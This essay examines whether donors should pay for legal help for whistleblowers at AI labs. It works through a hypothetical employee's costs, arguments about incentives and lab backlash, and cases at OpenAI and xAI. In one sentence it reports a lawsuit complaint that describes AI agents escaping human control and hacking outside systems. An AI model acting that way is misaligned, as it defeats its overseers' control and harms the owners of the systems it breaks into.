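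A lawyer who charges nothing up front may still not cover a lawsuit's other expenses, such as expert witnesses, sworn interviews before trial, filing fees and travel. Some firms advance this money and deduct it from the winnings, while others require the client to pay it whatever the result. Under the second arrangement, a client who loses owes nothing for the lawyer's time but could owe tens of thousands of dollars in expenses. A fairly small grant can help such a client a great deal.

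### Ruth's budget

Suppose Ruth goes home on her last day and contacts Psst from her own laptop. She describes her problem in general terms and attaches no documents. Gibson is licensed in California, according to Psst's *About Us*, so Ruth can get privileged advice on California law. The lawyer tells her not to sign yet, not to delete anything, and to keep the test results out of her article.

On the third day a lawyer writes to the lab offering a plain release. If the lab agrees, Ruth keeps her shares and her freedom to criticise the lab, after perhaps 20 hours of legal work. That work might cost her $11,500 if nobody did it for free.

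Suppose instead that the lab refuses and cancels Ruth's 3,000 shares. Before she resigned, she had complained in writing to her manager that no outside experts had tested the model, though the lab had promised they would. She now reports this to California's Attorney General, then sues for the shares and for retaliation. The costs below are invented, but the lawyers' fees are within AIWI's range. They assume that the lawsuit lasts well over a year and that Ruth goes nine months without a salary.

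| Item | Cost | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| First advice on the contract | $4,000 | Free from Psst, The Signals Network or LASST's lawyers |
| Negotiating the exit terms | $7,500 | Uncertain, unless a provider treats it as part of a whistleblowing case |
| Preparing the report to the Attorney General | $6,000 | Psst, The Signals Network, LASST |
| Lawyers' fees for the lawsuit | $120,000 | The Signals Network, LASST, Psst in part, or a contingency lawyer |
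| Experts, sworn interviews, court fees | $25,000 | Psst, The Signals Network, LASST |
| Nine months' living costs | $63,000 | Psst; The Signals Network for a short period |
| Therapy and security | $8,000 | Psst, The Signals Network |
| Total | $233,500 | |

In principle, somebody could pay for nearly everything. Funding for the negotiation is uncertain, which is awkward because exit agreements first drew attention to these employees. Without the complaint about outside experts, Ruth's claim would be an individual dispute over pay, and both Psst and LASST would have good reason to send her elsewhere. She would then need an ordinary employment lawyer or another volunteer like Lessig.

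A group may also lack the money to pay an eligible applicant. The Signals Network budgeted $105,000 for its protection programme, excluding staff and consultants, in the year to June 2026. Ruth's lawsuit would use up all of it. Spread over the 79 people the group supported in 2025, that is about $1,300 each. Psst's entire start-up funding would cover fewer than two cases like Ruth's. These groups can afford a lot of early advice but very little litigation.

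Ruth might still find a lawyer who would take the case for a percentage of what she wins, because the shares at stake are worth $600,000. If she won the full amount and the lawyer took a third, she would pay the lawyer $200,000 and keep $375,000 after $25,000 in other expenses. The court might also order the lab to pay some or all of her legal fees. With this kind of lawyer, a $25,000 grant for the other expenses would be enough to get her into court, and a provider could more plausibly afford that.

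If an employee sued the lab and lost, she would owe her contingency lawyer nothing, but she would have no shares and might earn less for years. The lab could also countersue if it thought she had revealed its secrets. The funds list her defense costs among the expenses they may cover, but not any damages a court might order her to pay.

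## The arguments for and against paying for legal help

In May 2024, some people in the AI safety movement had money to offer but weren't sure how to spend it. One commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* invited anyone with a good plan that needed funding to get in touch, but said it wasn't clear there was anything useful to do. On LessWrong, two would-be donors asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, to tell them if an opportunity came up.

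Forum members made three proposals that month. The LessWrong user simeon_c wanted funders to give Kokotajlo money or public recognition for refusing to sign. Another user in the same discussion thought funding a lawsuit against OpenAI would be better. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter under *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI* listed seven safety-focused people who had left the company in recent months, and suggested guaranteeing their legal fees if they broke their NDAs. The commenter had "no idea how sensible this is".

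People have offered four main arguments for spending money in these ways, and each supports a different kind of help.

### Getting insiders' information

One argument for paying for legal help is that lab employees have information the public needs, fear of legal trouble keeps some of them silent, and a lawyer can remove that fear cheaply. A commenter on *Call for Attorneys* wanted to "liberate" people who had signed OpenAI's agreement "so that we can use their information".

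There is good evidence from other fields that insiders find things outsiders miss. AIWI cites a 2007 PricewaterhouseCoopers study in which whistleblowers detected 43% of fraud at private corporations, while professional auditors detected 19%. Fraud is easier to confirm than a dangerous capability, though, because it usually leaves a trail of payments.

There is also evidence that people keep quiet because they fear the consequences of speaking up. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2020) looked at large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after the increases, and the effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely. These employees were afraid of losing their income, which isn't quite the same as fearing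 a lawsuit.

The weakest premise is that a lawyer can remove the fear. If Ruth asks about the non-disparagement clause, she may learn that it is probably void and publish her article. If she asks about the failed safeguard trials, the lawyer will confirm that she can't safely give the results to a newspaper. Her fear was justified, and she now has better reasons to keep quiet in public. Legal advice can therefore lead to more criticism based on public facts and more reports to officials, but it won't make public most of the confidential information the commenter hoped to use.

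Another commenter on *Call for Attorneys* doubted that former OpenAI staff needed charity, since they had the resources to coordinate and hire their own lawyers. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages about $1.5 million per worker, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. But much of that stock may be hard to sell, and the secrecy clause made it difficult for former staff to coordinate. Contractors and junior staff may also have far less than the average.

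A better reply is that free legal advice can change whether an employee speaks out, even if she could easily afford to pay for it. Someone who would mildly like to criticise her old company, but mostly wants a quiet life, has little reason to spend $4,000 and several evenings finding out whether she is allowed to, because most of the benefit of her speaking would go to other people.

A lawyer can do less for people who stay silent for other reasons. In interviews for AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, many lab insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", and subtle consequences are hard to sue over. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing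 programmes or unsure that regulators will investigate. A lawyer can help with the first problem by telling Ruth which office to write to, but can't make that office investigate.

### One ruling for many contracts

A second argument is that one case could help hundreds of people. If many employees have signed the same clause and a court declares it void, all of them can rely on the ruling. The LessWrong user who wanted to sue OpenAI made this argument, and thought a precedent would make former employees much more comfortable speaking than the chance that strangers would raise money for them, which some might never hear about.

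This works only if the case ends in a public decision, not a settlement or a private arbitration ruling. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that all the affected employees bring a joint claim in arbitration, which would be cheaper than going to court. They could do so only if they had not signed away the right to act as a group, and a private victory would still do little to help staff at other labs.

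A court could also uphold the clause, and people who had been willing to break it on the chance that it was void would then have to obey it. A donor who wants a precedent therefore has to choose the client and the contract carefully. The best test case would involve someone who received nothing in return for signing and has criticised the company using only public facts.

A simpler reason for doubt is that useful law already existed. A commenter under *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* pointed out that former staff might be able to use section 12964.5 of California's Government Code and the labor board's decision about the Michigan hospital. Both were in force while OpenAI was still handing out its agreements, but even the employees they protected got no benefit if nobody had told them about these protections.

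A public legal opinion would address that problem. A lawyer could analyse the standard contract and publish an explanation of which parts are probably void. One commenter guessed that this would cost a few thousand dollars. The opinion would not bind a court, and a cautious employee would still want advice on her own documents. But it would reach both current and former staff, including people who would never contact a lawyer. When many people have signed the same clause, paying for an opinion first looks better than starting with a lawsuit. A lawsuit makes more sense if the lab keeps enforcing the clause after the opinion is published.

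### Rewarding people who refuse to sign

simeon_c's proposal rests on incentives. If employees see that someone who refused a bad contract ended up poor, they will sign. If they see that donors made up part of the loss, more of them will refuse. simeon_c thought that reimbursing everything might be too much for funders, but that a partial payment would both thank Kokotajlo and encourage others.

Financial regulators already pay whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 of them, an average of roughly $5 million each. But the SEC pays only after a successful enforcement action, so it has some assurance that the report was good. A donor who rewards Ruth for refusing to sign an exit agreement has no such assurance, but needs it less, because she accuses nobody by refusing.

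The LessWrong user who preferred a lawsuit observed that compensating employees would reward OpenAI for behaving badly, since the company would keep the cancelled equity while donors covered the employees' loss. A generous scheme could also become very expensive if many employees used it. If 50 people each gave up as much as Kokotajlo risked, replacing their equity would cost $85 million.

Some people will speak out without a financial reward. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, and his post warning that AI could kill everyone had more than 115 million views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. His case is only weak evidence against the incentive argument, because he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and nobody can count the people who considered doing the same and stayed.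 It also suggests a drawback to paying people. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but if a donor had replaced his shares, Anthropic could have replied that he was being paid to criticise it.

Donors can reduce these problems by promising to pay only if the lab carries out its threat. Suppose a donor tells Ruth, before her last day, that he will replace her 3,000 shares if she refuses to sign and the lab cancels them. If the chance of cancellation is one in ten, the promise costs him $60,000 on average, not $600,000. Ruth breaks no contract by refusing, so he is not paying for a breach. The lab's leaders might feel less guilty about cancelling her shares if they knew that someone would compensate her, so the donor has good reason to keep the promise private.

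Habryka argued that having signed such an agreement with a major AI company, especially a non-disparagement agreement, should probably rule a person out of leadership jobs in AI safety. That would give anyone who wanted such a job a professional reason to refuse to sign, at no cost to donors. Another user strongly disagreed about ordinary NDAs, having signed at least three with OpenAI, one of them just to attend an event, but agreed that a secret non-disparagement agreement should probably disqualify people from jobs where others might take their silence about a company as a good sign. An employer can apply that rule only if it knows who has signed, and this was hard to know with OpenAI's agreement.

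### Sharing the cost fairly

Someone who warns the public about a real danger may lose her job and savings, while everyone else benefits and pays nothing. Many people find that unfair, whether or not compensating her would lead more people to speak up.

The losses can last even when the whistleblower wins. AIWI describe Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla after an incident he had helped to prevent. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, and is still unemployed. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, studied the career, financial and social consequences for up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act. Citing that research, AIWI say such whistleblowers can expect about $140,000 on average. People who warn about a danger that breaks no law can't expect even that, so they have the strongest claim to help on grounds of fairness.

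Fairness is a poor reason to replace a rich employee's equity in full. Kokotajlo told forum members that his family was doing fine and asked them not to worry. A donor with a limited budget might do more for fairness by helping annotation workers at xAI, who are unlikely to have $1.7 million in equity. More than 30 of them reported in 2025 that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material.

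Legal charities differ on how much a client's means should matter. Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower organisation, charges clients a greatly reduced rate, represents unemployed clients without resources for free, and asks clients to contribute to litigation costs according to their means. LASST helps whistleblowers whatever their means. That policy is sensible if the aim is to get information, since a wealthy insider may know more than a poor one, but it is harder to defend if the aim is fairness.

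If a lab has unlawfully punished someone, it is fairest for the lab to pay that person's legal costs. Government Accountability Project notes that a client who wins or settles a retaliation claim can usually recover litigation costs. A donor could lend Ruth the money for her lawsuit, ask for it back if the lab pays, and write it off if she loses. The same $25,000 might then help several people in turn.

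### Whether labs would hire fewer worried people

The most serious objection to funding legal action is that labs might stop hiring people who care about safety. A lab that knows donors will pay its safety researchers' lawyers may see each new safety hire as a potential lawsuit. It could then hire fewer safety researchers or tell them less. The movement would get a few public warnings, but fewer people inside the labs would be in a position to prevent the danger.

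A commenter on LessWrong worried that guaranteeing legal fees, which would encourage people to break their NDAs, could lead labs to turn away people who worry about AI. One reply was that this could be a good thing, because such people may become less worried after years at a company that dismisses the danger, and may end up making it worse.

This reply is an argument against safety-minded people taking these jobs at all, whether or not donors pay for legal help. It also conflicts with the argument from information, because if nobody inside the labs worries about safety, nobody there will warn the public. Someone can believe that labs change people's minds and still support paying for lawyers, but they can't welcome the disappearance of worried employees and also count on those employees to speak up.

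The people who signed the 2024 open letter are better evidence. According to AIWI, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind. Publicly criticising the labs, with a well-known lawyer on their side, did not make them unemployable. This is only partly reassuring, because the letter revealed no secrets and Anthropic was hiring critics of a competitor. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 may have more trouble finding work at a lab.

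Labs can also lose safety staff for reasons unrelated to donors. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Even if donors had refused to pay for legal help in order to protect jobs like these, many of the people in them would still have left.

Labs seem more likely to share less with their staff than to stop hiring people who think about risk. A lab that needs someone to test its models can't easily avoid hiring such people, but it can limit which documents they see. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, executives fear that companies will become unmanageable and that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Some labs already act on such fears. AIWI report that OpenAI's security team built a version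 of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later leaked. One AI company, which AIWI's founder would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter for urging companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems.

How a lab reacts will probably depend on what donors pay for. If donors promise to cover the legal fees of anyone who breaks an NDA, leaks become more likely, which gives the lab a good reason to restrict access. The lab has much less reason to do so if donors pay for an hour with a lawyer who tells Ruth to keep the test results out of her article. Nobody has published figures on whether labs with more legal disputes hire fewer safety staff, so the size of the effect is a guess. The risk of a backlash is a reason to avoid the fee guarantee, but a weak reason to refuse Ruth an early consultation.

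### Weak claims, selected cases and leaked secrets

Free lawyers might also attract people with bad cases. An employee who has lost an argument about a product launch could describe it as a safety issue and get a donor to pay for the dispute. However, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that higher unemployment benefits led not only to more complaints but also to inspectors finding more violations and imposing more penalties. The extra complaints therefore included real problems, though the share of weak ones may have risen too. It is also harder for an inspector to check whether an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell than to examine a machine in a factory.

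Donors sometimes have to decide with very little information. In one appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a supporter asked for help with the expenses of a lawsuit. The plaintiff was allegedly the victim of a crime by the leader of an unnamed lab. A law firm had agreed to work for a share of the winnings, which suggests its lawyers thought the case had a good chance. But the supporter could not describe the evidence without interfering with the legal process, so readers had to trust the supporter's judgement. The plaintiff had also pledged 10% of any proceeds to the AI safety and governance community, which gave the people deciding whether to fund the case a financial interest in it.

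Donors may fund a set of cases that is misleading as a whole, even if each case is sound. AIWI's guide says that legal defence funds are free to accept or reject any case. LASST also campaigns on the labs' conduct, and has opposed OpenAI's restructuring and publicised the fact that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation. This doesn't mean it would turn away a good case against another lab. But an employee who believes that her lab's safety team exaggerated a danger to get a rival's product banned may be reporting serious misconduct, and she would reasonably wonder whether a fund run by people worried about AI would help her.

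The published record has a similar problem. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases related to AI safety and published 22. Six of those involved named people, and in all six some change at the company followed. Donors who read only those six would overestimate what their money is likely to achieve. A fund could help by reporting, without identifying anyone, how many applications it received about each lab, how many it accepted and how many produced no result.

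A carelessly run fund could also encourage leaks of legitimate secrets, just as an overly broad whistleblower law could. According to AIWI, LASST tries to avoid this by limiting its fund to lawful whistleblowing in good faith, telling applicants to leave confidential information out of their first message, and preferring to pay costs after they arise.

Under those rules a lawyer may well prevent leaks. All 16 anonymous cases that AIWI collected reached the public through journalists. Some of those insiders might have gone to a regulator if someone had explained how.

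The fee guarantee would instead encourage people to break their contracts, and it might not protect them. When the idea came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person replied that legal fees may not be the largest cost they face. A former OpenAI employee could also have owed damages and lost her equity, and the donor could have been liable too.

After the 2024 open letter, another forum user asked whether donors could in effect buy the information behind the NDAs. A commenter answered that people would overvalue secrets out of curiosity, and that insiders might withhold information until someone promised them money. The user suggested that trusted experts such as Bengio, Hinton and Russell could hear the secret first and judge whether it was worth paying for. But telling the experts would usually breach the NDA too, so the insider would have to take a legal risk before knowing whether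 anyone would pay.

### What $1.7 million would buy

Kokotajlo put the value of his equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to the NZ Herald. A donor could have spent that much on replacing his equity or on paying other people's lawyers. At the legal fees AIWI quotes for retaliation cases, the money would have covered between 8 and 85 cases.

| Use of the money | Cost of each | How many $1.7 million would cover |
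|---|---|---|
| Replacing Kokotajlo's equity | $1,700,000 | 1 |
| Retaliation cases at the top of AIWI's range | $200,000 | 8 |
| Retaliation cases at the bottom of AIWI's range | $20,000 | 85 |
| Everything in Ruth's budget, including living costs | $233,500 | 7 |
| Expenses only, where a lawyer works for a share of the winnings | $25,000 | 68 |
| Advice and negotiation before any dispute | $11,500 | 147 |

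This comparison leaves out a good deal, so lawyers may not be the much better value that these figures suggest. A case against a lab could cost far more than AIWI's range. *WithMe Test Case 001*, a funding request on Manifund for one AI whistleblower's lawsuit, put the expected cost at $3 million to $8 million, which is 15 to 40 times the top of that range. If the applicant's own estimate is right, $1.7 million would not pay for even one such case.

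There may also be too few suitable cases. AIWI's later search for whistleblowing cases related to AI safety found only a little over 70, some of them years old and not all involving retaliation, so a donor could not have found 85 good retaliation cases at AI labs in 2024. The money might have gone unspent for years, or gone to weaker claims.

The cases also differ in value. One well-founded warning about a model that can help make a biological weapon could matter more than 84 disputes over bonuses. A lawsuit can fail or end in a private settlement, whereas Kokotajlo had already refused to sign before anyone proposed paying him. However, a donor may recover some of the money spent on a successful lawsuit, but not money given to replace someone's equity.

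The calculation also leaves out the effect on other employees. Publicly replacing one person's equity might persuade ten more to refuse, or it might only persuade them to ask for money first. Some employees would have given much of the money away. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former OpenAI employee said they had made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. In a case like that, replacing the equity mostly moves money from one charitable purpose to another.

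The largest omission is that Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. A donor who had paid him $1.7 million in mid-May 2024 would have compensated him for a loss that OpenAI reversed within days. Habryka came to think funding a legal defence was a slightly better use of money than compensation, though he guessed that both were worth funding. A donor who had promised to replace the equity only if OpenAI cancelled it could have done both with the same money, because the whole $1.7 million would have been free to spend on lawyers by the end of the month.

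## What employees' legal actions have changed

By December 2026, no AI lab employee was publicly known to have won a court ruling over a safety warning. Some disputes are only months old, others never reached a court, and outsiders would not know about any private settlements. But since 2024, labs have rewritten contracts, one has published its whistleblowing policy, and OpenAI has changed a major corporate plan. Employees with lawyers contributed to some of these changes.

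### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. By early 2025 it was planning to let the for-profit arm buy its independence. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was already suing the company for straying from its mission. That April, twelve former employees who shared his complaint asked to comment on the lawsuit, in a request filed by Lawrence Lessig. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that their brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them to it. Because they weren't parties to the lawsuit, they couldn't win anything for themselves.

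Less than two weeks later, nine former employees and more than 20 other experts wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Five people joined both efforts. The signatories argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had a legal duty to the public, and that giving up control over very powerful AI would violate it. They asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, demand more information and keep the nonprofit in charge.

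Appealing to the attorneys general was more promising than appealing to the judge, because OpenAI needed both attorneys general to approve its restructuring and had to finish it by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment. OpenAI replied that the changes would strengthen the nonprofit, and that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The letter's organisers answered that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed it worked at Anthropic.

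In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI partly gave way and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general allowed a revised plan to go ahead that October, with conditions on safety and oversight. The for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, and its investors' returns are no longer capped. The signatories got their main demand, at least formally, but did not stop the restructuring.

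A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Any influence the former employees' brief may have had was not enough to win the case.

### The executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues believe almost nobody could prove that the dismissal was retaliation, and they use her case to argue for a stronger federal law.

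That may be too pessimistic for California. Under the state's general whistleblower law, as under SB 53, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI once she had shown that a protected complaint probably played a part. She might have more trouble showing that the complaint was protected. An employee who says a product will be bad for children isn't necessarily reporting a violation of law, and a sexual chat feature is very different from the catastrophes SB 53 covers.

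She is not publicly known to have sued, and no lawyer or funder has announced that they are helping her. Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissal is right.

### The engineer who sued xAI

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. He had joined xAI in 2024 and became one of its leaders within months. According to his complaint, Elon Musk expected the company to test its models properly for safety, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. Kim claims Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. He is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge and has not said how much money he wants.

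Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* adds that Kim's concerns included discriminatory bias in Grok. Kim filed the lawsuit three days before SpaceX's planned stock market debut, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. No ruling or settlement had become public by December, and it isn't known who is paying for the case.

Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect, so he has to rely on older law, which protects employees who report violations but not those who warn of dangers. He therefore argues in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. xAI could respond that predicting violations doesn't count as reporting them.

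A ruling for Kim on this point could help many other employees. An employee worried about a legal but dangerous model could often name a law that the company would end up breaking if it released the model. In California, this would close much of the gap that the signatories of the 2024 letter complained about, without a new statute. If Kim settles, other employees won't benefit in this way.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn

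Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, have so far not taken the company to court. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, denying misconduct and warning that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

The three researchers described different disputes. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni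 had been working with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored, and said he had removed sensitive details from anything he shared.

An OpenAI spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside group, and the company denied in an internal memo that it dismisses people for raising concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed which information it meant. OpenAI agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including putting outside safety auditors inside the company, but did not offer to rehire them.

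The three researchers OpenAI dismissed would have a hard time in court if the dispute is about what they told outsiders. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this didn't make the dismissals right, and that he would wait for more facts (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The researchers would have a better case if they could show that OpenAI was actually punishing them for something they had reported internally. All three had posted publicly in September about safety or the need for labs to slow down, but California's whistleblower laws do not protect public posts.

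Politicians reacted faster than any court could have. Representative Greg Casar called the dismissals "outrageous" within days, and by the end of October twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin. They also wanted OpenAI to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight existed. In 2024 a few days of bad publicity had been enough to make OpenAI drop a contract clause, but reinstating three people would have been a much bigger concession because it would have meant admitting that its investigation was wrong.

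### No known lawsuit under SB 53

SB 53's whistleblower section has been in force since January 2026, and no employee is publicly known to have sued under it. Employees may still have used it, because a report to California's Attorney General would normally stay confidential, and an employee whose employer obeys the law has no grounds to sue. On 1 October the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks. There is no public sign that an employee's report prompted it, and the incidents had already been in the news for months. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of the employee reports he has reviewed under SB 53, which should give the first real evidence of whether employees use the law.

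LASST has also gone to court without an employee. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, is one of the lawyers for four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026. The nonprofits want court orders under California's unfair competition law, not damages. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens by describing incidents in which AI agents escaped human control and hacked outside systems, and cites news reports for several of them. Lawyers can therefore start at least some safety cases without asking an insider to risk anything, though they may need insiders later to prove what the companies knew.

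### What labs have published

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with support from more than 30 organisations and experts, including Psst, The Signals Network, LASST and Lessig. At a minimum, it asked labs to publish their full whistleblowing policies, so that anyone could see whom they cover, how the company investigates reports and how it protects the people who make them. It also asked for regular figures on how many reports each lab receives and resolves. AIWI's *AI Companies* said OpenAI was the only leading lab to have published its policy, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not.

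In January 2026 OpenAI was still the only major lab to have published its full policy, according to AIWI. Anthropic had shared some details and promised to publish the rest. OpenAI's policy had been public since October 2024, so the campaign's visible result after six months was Anthropic's promise.

OpenAI's policy describes how employees can raise concerns, prohibits retaliation and states their right to report to government agencies such as the SEC. The company expanded the policy in January 2026. AIWI found three significant weaknesses. The promise not to retaliate may be voluntary, so an employee might be unable to enforce it. It is unclear how independent the people who handle reports are from OpenAI's executives, lawyers and human resources department. The policy also doesn't rule out OpenAI using attorney-client privilege to keep its investigations out of a later lawsuit.

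Suppose Ruth reports the failed safeguard trials through a channel like this, and the lab has its lawyers investigate. They conclude that she was right. If the lab later dismisses her and she sues, it may be able to withhold the lawyers' conclusions under the same privilege that protects her conversations with a lawyer, even though her report started the investigation.

AIWI also cited its finding that many insiders distrust such channels. When it launched the campaign, it did not give a sample size or explain how it had chosen the people it asked. The finding is plausible, but it can't be used to estimate what share of lab staff distrust the channels, and people who talk to a whistleblowing group may well trust their employers less than other staff do.

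### What law firms advise companies

Law firms have given companies several reasons to treat worried employees more carefully. In its March 2026 update, Debevoise warned that people dismissed after raising concerns about AI safeguards may sue for retaliation under California or New York law. It advised companies that use AI to:

- check confidentiality and severance agreements for anything that might stop employees from going to the SEC
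- train managers in whistleblower protection
- answer complaints promptly, before a frustrated employee takes them outside
- take vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, since one valid point may be buried among weak ones
- protect the anonymity of people who report anonymously
- consider consulting a lawyer before cutting off a complainant's access to company systems or buildings.

Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) gave similar but more general advice on reporting channels, investigations and training.

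Some of this advice helps employees as well as companies, and Ruth would be better off at a lab whose managers had read it. But the firms' job is to protect companies. Debevoise recommends outside lawyers partly because they can strengthen a company's claim to keep its investigation privileged, which is the possibility that worries AIWI. It also advises companies to explain the costs and business reasons behind a decision, which could reassure an employee who lacked context or politely talk her out of a sound complaint.

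Debevoise's reasoning suggests that legal support can influence companies beyond the one being sued. The state laws it mentions threaten a company only if dismissed employees can find and pay for lawyers, so each well-funded lawsuit, even one that ends in a settlement, gives other companies more reason to follow Debevoise's advice. It is unknown how many labs have followed it.

### What happened to people who spoke

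Seven people signed the 2024 letter under their own names, and none seems to have left technical or policy work. Three now work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Carroll Wainwright has a technical job at an organisation he hasn't named. Ramana Kumar's employer is unknown, but he leads an open-source software project. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, days before he sued xAI.

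A general blacklist of critics would have prevented some of these careers. But several of the seven had protection that most employees lack. Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI in 2021 and had since worked at two AI safety organisations, so he risked no current job by signing. Hilton and Kokotajlo could find work in a movement that admires people who criticise labs. None of the former OpenAI staff among the seven is known to have returned.

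The other six signatories stayed anonymous, including four who worked at OpenAI at the time. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI identified them, promoted them or moved them to worse jobs. Even less is known about contractors and junior staff. A worker who labels data for Grok and complains about it can't expect a safety nonprofit to offer her a leadership post. Beri and Baker found that whistleblowing damaged about half of the careers they studied, which is a better guide to her prospects.

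### How much of the change lawyers caused

Legal support counts as necessary for a change if the change would probably not have happened without it, helpful if it made the change more likely or faster, and incidental if the change would have happened anyway. These are judgements about what would have happened otherwise, and some could be wrong.

| Change | Main pressure | Role of legal support |
|---|---|---|
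| OpenAI drops its non-disparagement clause and its threat to vested equity, May 2024 | Press coverage, after Kokotajlo's refusal | Incidental |
| Anthropic removes similar clauses, from June 2024 | Probably the coverage of OpenAI | Incidental |
| OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing policy, October 2024 | Press, senators, the SEC complaint | Helpful |
| OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control, 2025 | The two attorneys general | Helpful at most |
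| California passes SB 53 with whistleblower protections, September 2025 | Legislators, expert advice, campaigners | Helpful |
| Anthropic promises to publish its policy, by January 2026 | AIWI's campaign | Incidental |
| Google drops its ban on criticism by former employees from new contracts, November 2026 | Staff anger and press coverage | Incidental |

Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement before Lessig contacted him. Lessig offered legal help only after Piper's report, when OpenAI was already backing down. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for better legal protection, also credit media coverage for OpenAI's reversal.

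It is harder to tell whether legal action changed OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. The SEC lets anonymous whistleblowers claim a reward only if a lawyer represents them, so the people who complained about OpenAI's contracts in July 2024 needed a lawyer to stay both anonymous and eligible. Five senators then wrote to Altman in response to the complaint and the press coverage. In August, Senator Grassley asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. OpenAI's policy, published in October, acknowledged the right to go to the SEC, which was the main subject of the complaint.

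This sequence suggests cause and effect but doesn't prove it. OpenAI said it had "long had" the policy and was only making it public, and the senators might have written after the newspaper reports alone. The complaint probably gave them specific questions to ask, and OpenAI would probably have published something later or vaguer otherwise.

The former employees needed a lawyer to file their brief on the restructuring, but it is much less clear that OpenAI changed its plan because of them. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had already urged Bonta to halt the restructuring, Musk was suing, and the attorneys general had their own legal power to object. Unlike the others, the former employees knew first-hand what OpenAI had told its staff about the nonprofit. That may have made the objections more credible, but neither attorney general is known to have said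 so.

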